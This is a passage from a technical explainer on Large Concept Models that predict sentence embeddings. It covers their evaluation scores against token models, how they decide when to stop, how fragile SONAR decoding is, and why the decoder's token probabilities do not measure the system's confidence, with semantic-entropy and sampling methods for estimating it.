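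L2 is the squared distance $\lVert \hat x_n - x_n \rVert^2$ between the predicted and the true vector. The LCM paper calls it a Euclidean distance, but its formula squares it. Lower is better in principle, but L2 is also Base-LCM's training objective, so it favours averages. In the two-dimensional example, the average (1, 1) scores 2. A perfect sampler, which would pick each of the two sentences half the time, would score 4 on average, because half its picks would be wrong and score 8.

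Round-trip L2 first decodes the predicted vector into text, then encodes that text again and measures the squared distance from there:

$$\lVert \text{encode}(\text{decode}(\hat x_n)) - x_n \rVert^2$$

If a predicted vector isn't close to the vector of any real sentence, the decoder still produces text, but the vector of that text may be far from the prediction. A large difference between the two L2 scores therefore suggests that the predictions don't resemble real sentence vectors.

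Contrastive accuracy is the share of other sentences in the test batch that are further from the prediction than the true next sentence is. It excludes the true sentence's immediate neighbours in the text. Predictions unrelated to the context would score about 50%. Because the measure is relative, a prediction doesn't score higher just for being fairly close to every sentence.

The paraphrasing score measures repetition. It divides the prediction's highest cosine similarity to any earlier sentence by the same figure for the true next sentence:

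$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\max_{m<n} \cos(\hat x_n, x_m)}{\max_{m<n} \cos(x_n, x_m)}$$

A score above 1 means that the prediction resembles something already in the text more than the real continuation does.

The last measure, mutual information, brings token probabilities back from outside the system. Barrault and colleagues gave the decoded sentence to GPT-2, a small token model that OpenAI released in 2019, and compared its probability with and without the ten preceding sentences:

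$$\text{MI} = \frac{1}{|\hat s_n|}\left(\log p_{\text{GPT-2}}(\hat s_n \mid s_{n-10},\dots,s_{n-1}) - \log p_{\text{GPT-2}}(\hat s_n)\right)$$

Here $|\hat s_n|$ is the number of tokens. The paper prints the two logarithms in the opposite order, but that would give a negative score to a sentence that fits its context, which contradicts the paper's description and results. With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means the context makes each token about 2.7 times as probable on average. A score of 0 means the sentence fits no better here than it would anywhere else.

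These are GPT-2's probabilities, so they don't measure the LCM's confidence in its prediction. They also increase with a sentence's relevance, whether or not it is true. Anna's timetable would probably raise the probability of any sentence about trains, including one with the wrong departure time. The increase would be large for a copy of an earlier sentence, because token models readily predict repeated text.

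### The 2024 comparison

All five models had about 1.6 billion trainable parameters and learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. These are their scores on ROCStories, a set of stories that are typically five sentences long:

| Model | L2 | Round-trip L2 | Paraphrasing | Contrastive accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.177 | 0.237 | 1.85 | 72.4% | 0.062 |
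| One-Tower | 0.236 | 0.236 | 1.94 | 80.2% | 0.977 |
| Two-Tower | 0.233 | 0.231 | 2.09 | 80.6% | 1.137 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 0.236 | 0.237 | 1.68 | 76.0% | 0.610 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 0.240 | 0.246 | 1.87 | 81.1% | 0.682 |

Base-LCM comes by far the closest to the true vector, yet its sentences hardly fit the story. Its mutual information is equally poor on the other three test sets, at −0.105 on general web text, 0.071 on Wikipedia and −0.184 on Gutenberg books. Two-Tower scores between 0.684 and 1.307 on those sets.

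This is what the averaging problem would produce. Base-LCM's lead in L2 distance disappears once its predictions are decoded into sentences and re-encoded. Its distance rises by 0.054 to 0.060 on all four test sets, while the diffusion models' distance stays the same or falls slightly. Base-LCM also has the lowest contrastive accuracy on every test set, so its predictions lie near many other sentences as well as the true one. Barrault and colleagues offer averaging as a hypothesis and didn't test it directly, for example by checking whether Base-LCM does better where only one continuation makes sense. But averaging explains both the low L2 distance and the low scores on everything else, which would otherwise be hard to reconcile.

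After the round trip, Base-LCM and Two-Tower are about equally far from the true sentence, at 0.237 and 0.231, even though Two-Tower's sentences fit the story far better when scored with GPT-2. Distance from the true sentence is apparently a poor measure of how well a sentence continues the story.

The L2 scores also give a rough idea of how varied Two-Tower's samples are. If Base-LCM outputs the exact average, its score of 0.177 is the spread of the real continuations around that average. A perfect sampler would score twice as much, 0.354, but Two-Tower scores only 0.233. By the formula for squared error above, the 0.056 difference between Two-Tower's score and Base-LCM's is the spread of Two-Tower's samples around the average, about a third of the spread in real text. Base-LCM surely isn't perfect, which would make the true ratio higher. Still, strong guidance and weak starting noise should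 both reduce the samples' spread, and the low estimate suggests that repeated sampling at these settings would make the next sentence look more predictable than it is.

In a separate experiment on Two-Tower, Barrault and colleagues varied how training was distributed across noise levels. Concentrating it on a narrow range made the model behave more like Base-LCM. On web text, its L2 fell from 0.265 to 0.252, but its contrastive accuracy fell from 75.4% to 70.6% and its mutual information from 1.134 to 0.936. Spreading training over a wide range raised contrastive accuracy to 80.3% and L2 to 0.307. Changing the noise levels used in training can therefore trade closeness to the true vector for the ability to distinguish it from other sentences, even within one design.

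All five models repeat material from the context. Their paraphrasing scores range from 1.59 to 2.27 across the four test sets, so their predictions resemble something in the context roughly twice as much as the true next sentences do. The diffusion models have the highest scores, and some of their mutual information may come from repetition. Repetition can't explain all of it, because on web text Base-LCM has a higher paraphrasing score than Quant-LCM-d (1.96 vs. 1.81) but much lower mutual information (−0.105 vs. 0.359).

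These are the full results for the stories that the models wrote after training on instructions, next to those of the 1.4-billion-parameter token model:

| Model | Coherence (0 to 1) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Token model | 0.984 | 34.88 |
| One-Tower | 0.968 | 33.40 |
| Two-Tower | 0.938 | 33.64 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 0.847 | 30.87 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 0.704 | 28.01 |
| Base-LCM | 0.482 | 23.69 |

The coherence score comes from a model trained to distinguish natural documents from copies with their sentences reordered. Base-LCM does much worse on this score than the others, perhaps because it has to continue from its own averaged vectors instead of the true preceding text. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, trained small LCMs on children's stories, with three runs of each type, and also found that those trained with squared error did much worse than those trained with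 diffusion.

Quant-LCM-d, the version with learned probabilities over codes, came second to last. Quant-LCM-c beat it on stories and had higher mutual information on three of the four test sets. Barrault and colleagues suggest that exact codes may be harder to predict than a continuous vector. They also point out that SONAR was not designed for quantisation, which is why it needs so many large codebooks. In an embedding space designed for quantisation, the difference might shrink or disappear.

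The two diffusion models showed no consistent difference. The largest LCM, which has 7 billion parameters and is the one tested on news summaries, uses Two-Tower because it needs less memory. This LCM therefore produces samples but no probabilities.

### Knowing when to stop

A token model ends a text by producing a special end token, which has a probability at every position like any other token. An observer can see, for example, that the end token had a 30% probability after "noon.", and a developer can set that probability to zero until the text is long enough.

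An LCM has no end-of-text token, so Barrault and colleagues added the sentence "End of text." to every training document and encoded it with SONAR like any other sentence. Generation stops if the cosine similarity between a predicted vector and the vector of that sentence is above 0.9. It also stops if two predictions in a row have a similarity above 0.9, because the model is then probably repeating itself. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on answers that end with "End of response."

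Later developers have kept the method but not always the threshold. The code for Mimir-1.6B also uses 0.9. Dragunov and colleagues use 0.98 with the sentence "End of sequence." and generate at most 32 sentences.

It would be a mistake to read 0.9 as a 90% probability. Take an ideal Base-LCM and suppose that the text ends here with probability $p$. Suppose also that the average vector of all other continuations is at a right angle to the "End of text." vector and equally long. The prediction is a weighted mixture of the two vectors, and its similarity to "End of text." is

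$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}}$$

This exceeds 0.9 once $p$ is above 0.67. If the other continuations vary so much that their average is only half as long, the text stops once $p$ is above 0.51. So the same threshold can correspond to quite different probabilities, depending on what else might have come next.

Whether a diffusion LCM stops depends partly on chance. One run may generate an embedding near that of "End of text." while another run on the same context continues the story. The share of runs that stop would estimate how likely the model is to end the text there, though guidance would distort this estimate as it does any other count.

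The test for repetition can also end a text too early. If Anna's story listed the departures in a sentence each ("The train to Lyon leaves at noon. The train to Turin leaves at one."), the vectors might be similar enough to end the text in the middle of the list. A developer who wants longer texts can raise either threshold or apply it only after the first few sentences. But if the predicted vector is close to "End of text.", the decoder will probably write those words or something like them. A token model with its end token ruled out uses the next most probable token instead. A diffusion LCM can sample another vector, but Base-LCM produces only one for a given context.

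## Decoding a vector that no real sentence produced

Sentence vectors are separate points with empty space between them, so even a very good prediction will almost always be near a sentence vector rather than exactly on it. The averages that Base-LCM produces may be far from all of them.

The decoder cannot reject a vector that no real sentence produced, because its softmax gives valid token probabilities for any input. The output usually looks like a real sentence because the decoder was trained to produce them. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the decoder may in effect shift an odd vector to the nearest plausible region, so they also measure L2 distance after decoding the vector to text and re-encoding it.

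Barrault and colleagues warn, however, that small errors could produce vectors that don't decode into a correct sentence, and their own results show some loss of fluency. They used a classifier that estimates how likely a sentence is to be linguistically acceptable. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, their 7-billion-parameter LCM averaged 0.767 and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.973. When the models expanded a summary into a longer text, the LCM scored 0.474 and Llama 0.844. The human-written summaries scored only 0.850, so the classifier may be biased towards the style of token models. That bias could explain part of the gap on summaries, but probably not a score as low as 0.474.

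### How much noise a sentence survives

Barrault and colleagues call an embedding fragile if a small change to it can destroy much of the meaning of the decoded text. To measure this for a text $w$ with vector $x$, they add noise to the vector, decode it and compare the result with the original:

$$x_{\alpha,\epsilon} = \text{denormalize}\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\text{normalize}(x) + \sqrt{\alpha}\;\epsilon\right)$$

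$$w_{\alpha,\epsilon} = \text{decode}(x_{\alpha,\epsilon})$$

$$\text{fragility}(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\epsilon}\left[\text{score}(w, w_{\alpha,\epsilon})\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much of it is mixed in. The normalize step is the same rescaling that Base-LCM applies to its input, so the noise affects all 1,024 numbers on a similar scale. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the rescaled vector has a weight of 0.95 and the noise has a weight of 0.32. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the weights are reversed.

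The score measures how similar the two texts are. The minus sign makes fragility higher when less of the text survives. A sentence with an average score of 0.8 has a fragility of −0.8, while a more fragile one with an average of 0.3 has a fragility of −0.3. Barrault and colleagues used two scores, auto-encoding BLEU and the cosine similarity between vectors from mGTE, a text encoder unrelated to SONAR. The cosine score tolerates paraphrases better than BLEU does.

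One experiment took 50 million random text fragments and decoded nine noisy versions of each fragment's embedding, with $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. As the noise increased, BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity, so the exact wording tends to disappear before the general meaning does. A noisy vector for "The train leaves at noon" might decode as "The train departs at midday", which has a low BLEU score but nearly the same meaning. But high cosine similarity doesn't show that the details are right, since "The train leaves at six" would probably also be quite similar to the original.

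Both scores fell much faster with sentence length when noise was added. Without noise, SONAR's BLEU score is only 1–2% lower for long sentences than for short ones. Barrault and colleagues conclude that a limit of more than 250 characters per sentence would be extremely difficult for SONAR and the LCM. A likely reason is that a long sentence has to fit more detail into the same 1,024 numbers, so the differences between similar sentences are smaller and noise can hide them more easily.

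The most fragile 5% of the embeddings typically came from links, references, unique identifiers, numbers and text that mixes languages. Barrault and colleagues suspect that SONAR wasn't trained on such material or that its tokenizer handles it badly. Complex technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of similar length.

According to the same paper, SONAR reconstructs links and numbers surprisingly well from clean vectors. Reconstruction tests on real sentences therefore overstate how well these details would survive in an LCM, where the decoder works from predicted vectors. Small changes also matter most in these details, since one wrong letter makes a link useless, while a slightly reworded sentence in a story is usually fine. Barrault and colleagues note that the factual accuracy of fragile sentences "may easily be compromised".

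Anyone who feeds predicted vectors to SONAR's decoder needs it to tolerate some error in them. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), which uses sentence embeddings, including SONAR's, to turn recordings of brain activity into text, requires that vectors near the target still decode to text with a similar meaning.

Barrault and colleagues also tried giving fragile sentences less weight when they trained a Two-Tower LCM. Contrastive accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.5% on web text and from 78.8% to 80.7% on Wikipedia. But mutual information fell slightly on both, and they went back to equal weights. The method also makes the predictor learn less from sentences that contain numbers, which is a drawback for anyone who needs those numbers to be correct.

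### A decoder that tolerates noise

How fragile a sentence is depends on the decoder as well as the vector. Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned an English decoder on noisy vectors, using the noise formula above. As they increased the noise, both scores fell markedly more slowly with this decoder than with SONAR's standard one.

On clean vectors, the new decoder raised auto-encoding BLEU from 75.7 to 87.5 on C4, a collection of web pages, and from 75.9 to 87.6 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. We can't credit all of these gains to the noise, because the decoders also differed in their languages and training data. The standard decoder covers 200 languages and was trained on translation data with rather short sentences, while the new one was specialised for English and trained on a sample of the LCM's own pre-training data. The gain was smallest on FLORES, at 8.5 points, compared with 11.8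 on C4, which would make sense if much of the improvement came from training on more suitable text. The comparison doesn't include a decoder trained on the same text without noise, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

A tolerant decoder helps an LCM write better text, but it may also make the predictor's errors harder to notice. This second effect is an inference, because Barrault and colleagues measured how much text the decoder recovers but not how noticeable the errors are.

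In Anna's example, the two possible continuations are the noon sentence at (2, 0) and the cancellation at (0, 2). If the predictor outputs (1.2, 0.8), a less tolerant decoder might write something garbled about a train that leaves at noon and was cancelled, and a reader would see that something had gone wrong. A more tolerant decoder might write "The train leaves at noon.", exactly as it would from (2, 0). The reader then can't tell whether the decoder corrected a slightly inaccurate prediction of the noon sentence or hid the fact that the predictor had averaged two almost equally likely continuations.

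A partial check for this is to encode the decoded sentence again and measure the distance between the new vector and the predicted one. In the example, the squared distance is 1.28, which would show that the predicted vector didn't match the text well. Unlike the round-trip L2 score, this check doesn't require the true next sentence, so it would work while the model is writing. But it can't detect an error when the predicted vector exactly matches the encoding of the wrong sentence.

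Work on images suggests that this limitation could be serious. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models (2026)* compares latents (the internal vectors that a decoder turns into a picture) from real images with latents from a generator. Decoding and re-encoding changed both sets by equally small amounts, yet a small classifier could easily tell them apart. The generator's latents looked normal individually but had a different distribution from the real ones. If sentence predictors make similar errors, decoding and re-encoding their vectors would miss many of them.

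### Words that come from the decoder

Duquenne and colleagues gave their warning about the decoder's internal language modelling in the context of translation and reconstruction, where the vector comes from a real sentence. It matters even more for predicted vectors, which may contain less usable information. For an ideal decoder, the probability of the next token has two parts:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; p(v \mid y_{\le t})$$

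The first factor is how common the token is after the words so far, as in ordinary language modelling. The second is how well the vector $v$ fits sentences that begin with those words followed by the new token.

Suppose the decoder has written "The train leaves at" and that "six" is generally six times as common as "noon" in this position. If the vector fits the noon sentence 100 times better, "noon" is about 17 times as probable as "six". If the vector is blurred and fits the noon sentence only three times better, "six" is twice as probable as "noon". The decoder then writes a fluent sentence with a departure time that comes from its training data, even though the vector still fits the noon sentence better.

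This probably explains part of the pattern in the fragility study. A decoder can complete "Halifax, Nova" from patterns in English text, but it can't recover the missing digits of an order number that way. Common phrases may survive noise partly because the decoder supplies the missing words, not because their vectors are more robust.

To see what a decoder contributes by itself, one can give it vectors with no content. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoDAR*, did this with a different kind of system. Their model uses diffusion to generate a sequence of vectors, one per token, whereas an LCM generates one vector per sentence. Their decoder reads the whole sequence while it writes. They measured generative perplexity, which is the perplexity that another model (here GPT-2 Large) assigns to generated text. They also measured diversity, by multiplying together the shares of two-, three-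 and four-word sequences that are distinct:

| Text | Generative perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded random noise | 14.24 | 0.0380 |
| Training text | 16.75 | 0.2191 |
| Training text after encoding and decoding | 25.07 | 0.2282 |
| Generated text, lowest-randomness setting | 47.71 | 0.1660 |

Text decoded from pure noise had the best perplexity, better even than the human-written training text. Shen and colleagues attribute this to highly repetitive output, which GPT-2 can predict easily. The diversity scores support this explanation. Their cube roots give a typical share of distinct sequences of about 34% for the decoded noise and 60% for the training text.

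A good perplexity score is therefore poor evidence that a decoder's text reflects its input. An evaluation of fluency alone might rate such a system highly even if the predictor had failed completely. Pure noise is an extreme test, since a trained predictor's output contains far more information. A decoder that writes one sentence at a time might also fail differently, for example by writing the same few stock sentences from many different vectors. The LCM fragility study doesn't settle this, because even its highest noise level left some of the original vector in the mixture.

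Shen and colleagues also tested how well two types of decoder recover tokens from vectors of real text. A linear classifier applied to each vector separately recovered 15.4% of the tokens when the vectors had 64 numbers each. A transformer decoder that also used the other vectors and the preceding tokens recovered 84.1%. With 768 numbers per vector, the figures were 29.7% and 91.5%. Context evidently makes a large difference, but the test doesn't show how much of this is due to language modelling rather than information in the neighbouring vectors. A transformer can also extract more complicated patterns from each vector than a linear classifier can.

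### Training on the predictor's own errors

Random noise may be a poor substitute for the errors that a predictor makes. *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work? (2026)* compares the two on ELF-B, a system that represents text as a sequence of vectors. Random perturbations raised cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct token, by 0.13, while the full error of a few-step generator raised it by 6.07. If these are natural logarithms, the random perturbations divided the correct token's probability by about 1.1 on average, and the generator's error by about 430.

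*Semantic Step Prediction (2026)* offers a possible explanation, based on experiments with a token model's hidden states (internal vectors). For a frozen baseline model, the predicted vector was closest to the correct reasoning step 70.2% of the time, but it produced the same next token as the true vector only 19.1% of the time. A prediction can be close to its target overall and still be wrong in the few directions that determine the next token. Random noise spreads across all directions, so relatively little of it affects those few.

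A decoder can also train directly on predicted vectors. Zhai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ViLFlow*, tried this with a model that builds on ELF-B to answer questions about images and write captions. They began with the vectors of a true answer or caption, added noise and had the frozen diffusion model estimate the clean vectors. They then trained a separate copy of the decoder to write the true text from that estimate, along with some training on clean vectors. For comparison, they trained another copy for the same number of updates on true vectors with random noise:

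| Additional decoder training | Correct answers (VQAv2) | Caption score (CIDEr) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.52% | 104.90 |
| True vectors with random noise | 62.48% | 104.79 |
| Predicted vectors | 63.39% | 107.17 |

VQAv2 is a set of questions about images, and CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches several human-written ones. The gains from predicted vectors are small but clearly larger than the variation between three runs. The extra training on noisy vectors made no difference, but the original decoder had already trained on such vectors and may have learned all it could from them. Meta's decoder started from one without that training, so noise may still have helped it. Zhai and colleagues also give their decoder the image and the question, which can help it correct a bad prediction, while SONAR's decoder has only the sentence vector.

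Decoder training can't repair every error. *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* argues that once a generator has averaged several possible continuations, its output no longer determines the correct token, so no change to the decoder can recover that token. Base-LCM has the same averaging problem.

Choosing training pairs would also be harder for an LCM, because a predicted vector may not mean the same thing as the true next sentence. If a diffusion LCM samples a cancellation where the real text has the train leaving at noon, pairing the two would train the decoder to write "noon" from a vector that means "cancelled". With enough such pairs, the decoder would learn to write what usually comes next instead of what the vector represents. Zhai and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from a noisy version of the true vectors, which keeps the estimate closer to the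 true text. A developer could do the same with a diffusion LCM, using only moderate noise.

*Omnilingual SONAR*, which describes SONAR's successor, mentions decoding an LCM's predictions as one reason to fine-tune the decoder, but Meta trains the decoder on vectors that the frozen encoder produces from real sentences. Dragunov and colleagues instead adapt the predictor, training it on the token probabilities of a frozen SONAR decoder.

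Another way to limit errors is to decode a prediction into text and encode that text again before continuing. Zhai and colleagues did this during the last ten steps of diffusion. Accuracy on VQAv2 rose from 62.97% to 63.39%, with no other change to the system. The caption score rose from 107.17 to 111.16, but they also reduced the noise in the late steps, which may explain part of the gain.

*Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction (2025)* reports a similar benefit for a model that reasons by predicting sentence vectors. When noise disturbed the vectors, decoding and re-encoding each step was more robust than passing the predicted vectors on directly. Performance fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems where one wrong number can ruin the answer. Re-encoding replaces a damaged vector with that of an actual sentence, which can stop small errors from building up,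 but it takes more computation and makes the decoder's guesses part of the context. If the decoder fills in "six" because the vector was unclear, the predictor will use a six o'clock departure as context for the rest of Anna's story.

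## Confidence: what the decoder's token probabilities measure

The decoder computes a probability for every token it writes, and a developer can log these probabilities as with an ordinary token model. But they don't measure uncertainty about which vector the predictor should have produced.

### Two factors, and only one in the log

To find the probability that the whole system writes a sentence $s$ after a context $c$, we have to take into account every vector $v$ that the predictor might have produced:

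$$p(s \mid c) = \int p(s \mid v)\; p(v \mid c)\; dv$$

The factor $p(s \mid v)$ is the decoder's probability for the sentence, the product of its token probabilities. The context doesn't appear in this factor because SONAR's decoder never receives it. The factor $p(v \mid c)$ describes how likely the predictor is to output each vector. Recorded token probabilities therefore give $p(s \mid v)$ only for the vector that the predictor produced.

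Suppose Anna has applied for a building permit and the text says that a committee met to decide. "The application was approved." and "The application was rejected." are equally likely to come next. A diffusion LCM samples a vector for the approval, and the decoder gives "approved" a probability of 0.97. If it had received the vector for the rejection, it would have given "approved" 0.01 after the same three words. The system's probability for "approved" at this point is

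$$0.5 \times 0.97 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.49$$

The 0.97 correctly reflects how well the word fits this vector, but it is not evidence about whether the committee approved the application. Given the other vector, the decoder would probably have written "rejected" with a similarly high probability.

Whether the system writes "approved" is a yes-or-no outcome with a variance of 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. If we fix the vector, the average remaining variance is about 0.02, so the decoder's probabilities cover 8% of the total uncertainty and the other 92% comes from the choice of vector. The exact shares depend on the invented numbers, but the decoder's share will be small whenever it decodes vectors accurately.

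Base-LCM is a special case because it always outputs the same vector $f(c)$ for a given context. The integral then reduces to $p(s \mid f(c))$, so the decoder's probability really is the system's probability for the text. It still isn't a good measure of confidence. In the story about the train, suppose the noon departure has a probability of 60% and the cancellation 40%. An ideal Base-LCM outputs their average, (1.2, 0.8), which is at a squared distance of 1.28 from the noon vector and 2.88 from the cancellation vector. Suppose also that the decoder learned from vectors with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that both sentences were equally common in its training data. An ideal decoder would then favour noon by a ratio of

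$$\exp\left(\frac{2.88 - 1.28}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, "noon" gets a probability above 0.999, and with $\sigma = 1$ it gets 0.69. Neither is 0.60, and the two differ only because of the noise the developers chose for training the decoder. Dragunov and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training a predictor on the decoder's token probabilities, so that the whole system learns them as a likelihood.

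In an LCM, low decoder probabilities are more informative than high ones. If the decoder gives "noon" a probability of only 0.3, the vector may be unclear about the time, perhaps because it isn't close to the vector of any real sentence or because the detail is fragile. Or the decoder may just be splitting probability between "noon" and "midday". Someone checking a text could treat low values as warnings but shouldn't be reassured by high ones.

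### Estimating the missing factor by sampling

With a diffusion LCM, we can estimate the system's probability by drawing several vectors for the same context, decoding each one and counting how often "approved" appears. For $n$ samples, the standard error of the count is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{10}} \approx 0.16$$

Ten samples could therefore easily contain three approvals or seven. A hundred samples would reduce the standard error to 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2,500. Averaging the decoder's probabilities instead of counting words barely lowers the standard error (to 0.15 with ten samples), because most of the variation comes from the vectors.

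Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Meta's diffusion LCMs generate each vector in 40 steps, and guidance requires two predictions per step, one with the context and one without it. Sampling ten vectors therefore takes about 800 predictions, plus ten runs of the decoder. A token model computes its probability for "approved" in the single pass it already runs to generate text.

When the samples are quite different sentences, it is harder to find the probability of one word. If a vector decodes as "The committee asked for more documents.", there is no place in that sentence where "approved" competes with "rejected". We can still feed the decoder the words "The application was" together with each sampled vector $v_i$, and weight the vectors by how well they fit those words:

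$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, c) \approx \frac{\sum_i p(y_{<t} \mid v_i)\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v_i)}{\sum_i p(y_{<t} \mid v_i)}$$

In an example with ten vectors, four encode an approval, four a rejection and two a request for documents. The first eight give the opening words a probability of 0.9, and the last two give them almost zero. After those words, "Approved" again has a probability of 0.49, but the whole sentence about the approval has a probability of only about 0.35, because the text might not mention the decision. Combining the vectors' probabilities this way restores the kind of number a token model shows at every position, with some sampling error. The method follows directly from the integral, but Barrault and colleagues don't report trying it.

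More samples reduce the random error but not the bias from the generation settings. Suppose approvals and rejections are equally common in general, and this context makes an approval 60% likely. At the default guidance of 3, approvals would make up about 77% of the samples, so even a thousand samples would give an estimate near 77% instead of 60%.

A developer could measure confidence with guidance off and the full starting noise, then return to the usual settings to generate text. But the measured system would then differ somewhat from the one that writes the text. Barrault and colleagues found that output quality is sensitive to the starting noise, so some of the extra variety might just be bad sentences.

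### Grouping samples by meaning

Counting a word also fails when the samples express the same thing differently, as with "The application was approved." and "The committee granted the permit." Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by sorting sampled answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a language model or a specialised classifier decides. Semantic entropy measures how evenly the samples are spread over the groups:

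$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of group $k$. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they are evenly split between two meanings.

In the standard version, $p_k$ depends on the probability that the model gives to each answer. A discrete version uses only the share of samples in each group, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well. An LCM can't supply the probability of an answer, but it can use the discrete version. Replacing that probability with the decoder's $p(s \mid v)$ would be a mistake. If the decoder gives a short approval 0.8 and a long rejection 0.2, the approval would count four times as much, even though the predictor sampled each once.

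Farquhar and colleagues tested six token models on five sets of questions, with ten answers per question. They measured success by AUROC, here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, and entropy computed from the probabilities of the exact token sequences scored 0.691. The answers averaged 96 characters, about as long as the sentences an LCM handles.

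Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time. If the training data contained an old timetable, all ten samples might give the same wrong departure time, and the entropy would be zero.

Another difficulty with an LCM is that the next sentence can change the subject. Farquhar and colleagues met this problem when they checked biographies written by GPT-4. A resampled sentence might describe the person's family one time and their profession the next, which shows uncertainty about the order of the facts but not about the facts themselves. So they split each biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared three new answers with the original claim.

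Resampling the next sentence comes most naturally to an LCM, but high entropy after "Anna checked the timetable." may only mean that the story could go in many directions. To measure uncertainty about the departure time, we would have to ask the LCM when the train leaves and sample its answers. Barrault and colleagues tested their models on stories, summaries and expanded summaries, so it is unclear how well they answer questions.

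#### Too few samples, too many comparisons

Ten samples also tend to underestimate entropy, because they miss some of the less likely meanings. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the leading term of this bias as

$$\frac{r-1}{2n}$$

for $r$ possible meanings and a large number of samples $n$. With two meanings and ten samples, the entropy comes out too low by about 0.05, which hardly matters next to 0.69. With many meanings, ten samples are too few for the formula to apply, and the error can be enormous. Ten samples can never give an entropy above ln 10, or 2.3, even if there are a thousand equally likely continuations and the true value is 6.9.

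McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed the underestimate on token models and borrowed a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't seen yet. If $n$ samples contain $k$ different meanings and $f_1$ of those occur only once, the estimated total number of meanings is

$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

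Ten samples with five meanings, three of which occur only once, suggest about seven meanings in all. If every sample has a different meaning, the formula divides by zero, which could happen often with open-ended next sentences. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use an estimate based on how similar the answers are. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, their combined method reduced the mean squared error of the entropy estimate from 1.68 to 0.80, measured against an estimate from 100 samples. *SENECA* (2026) points out that discrete entropy has no unbiased estimator in general, so no correction can remove the bias in every case.

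Comparing the answers can take more computing time than the rest of the method. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. In the experiments for *SENECA*, grouping the answers took about three days on one processor, while everything else run on that processor took a few hours.

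*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method for token models that takes less compute. It trains small classifiers to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states. An LCM also has hidden states, so a developer could generate many samples once, train a probe on them and then estimate the entropy of new texts without sampling. No one appears to have published an attempt at this.

### Scores taken directly from the predictor

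We could measure how far apart the sampled vectors are without decoding them. This takes little compute, but distances between SONAR vectors don't reliably reflect differences in fact. Changing a number in a sentence may move its vector very little, so doubt about whether a departure is at six or at two could produce a much smaller spread than doubt about whether the story turns next to the weather or to Anna's luggage. Barrault and colleagues also caution that SONAR's training places sentences with very similar meanings close together but offers "no special guarantees" for sentences that are only loosely related, so a spread twice as large needn't mean twice the uncertainty.

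A single run of a diffusion LCM may give a very noisy estimate of the spread of its samples without extra computation. In an ideal model without guidance, the first guess from pure noise is the average of all possible continuations, so the squared distance from that guess to the final vector, averaged over many runs, equals the spread.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes comparable scores for diffusion models that fill in masked tokens. These scores include how often the predictions change between steps and how probable each token is when the model fills it in. An LCM has no tokens at this stage, but a developer could track how much its estimate of the clean vector still changes in the late steps. Whether these changes predict errors is an open question.

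#### Code probabilities

Quant-LCM-d does give learned probabilities at the predictor stage, but their product is the probability of one sequence of codes, and many sequences can decode to the same sentence. If 1,000 sequences with a probability of 0.0004 each decode to "The application was approved.", that sentence has a probability of 0.4. The log would record only 0.0004, the probability of the sequence the model generated. Finding all the other sequences isn't feasible, so estimating the sentence's probability requires sampling here too.

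The first few codes might be more useful on their own. The codebooks run from coarse to fine, so an even spread of probability over the first one may indicate doubt about the general content of the sentence. This measure needs no sampling. But the vectors for an approval and a rejection could easily share their first codes, since the sentences are nearly identical apart from the outcome.

Counts from samples also depend on the sampling settings. To generate stories, Barrault and colleagues restricted Quant-LCM-d to the three most probable entries at each step, so counts from those samples leave out all less probable entries.

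#### Densities

A diffusion model defines a probability density over vectors, at least implicitly, but the density is difficult to compute. Variational bounds limit it from one side. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) predict one vector for every few tokens and treat the density of the next vector as intractable. They train and evaluate their model using samples instead, with a score called BrierLM in place of perplexity.

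Even an exact density wouldn't be the probability of a text. To get that, we would have to add up the density over the whole region of vectors that decode to the sentence. Suppose vectors had only one number and the density were constant within each region:

| Sentence | Density | Width of region | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application was approved. | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The application was rejected. | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

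The approval has five times the density but only a third of the probability. Real regions have 1,024 dimensions, and their sizes probably vary widely. A fragile sentence should have a small region, because a little noise can change its text.

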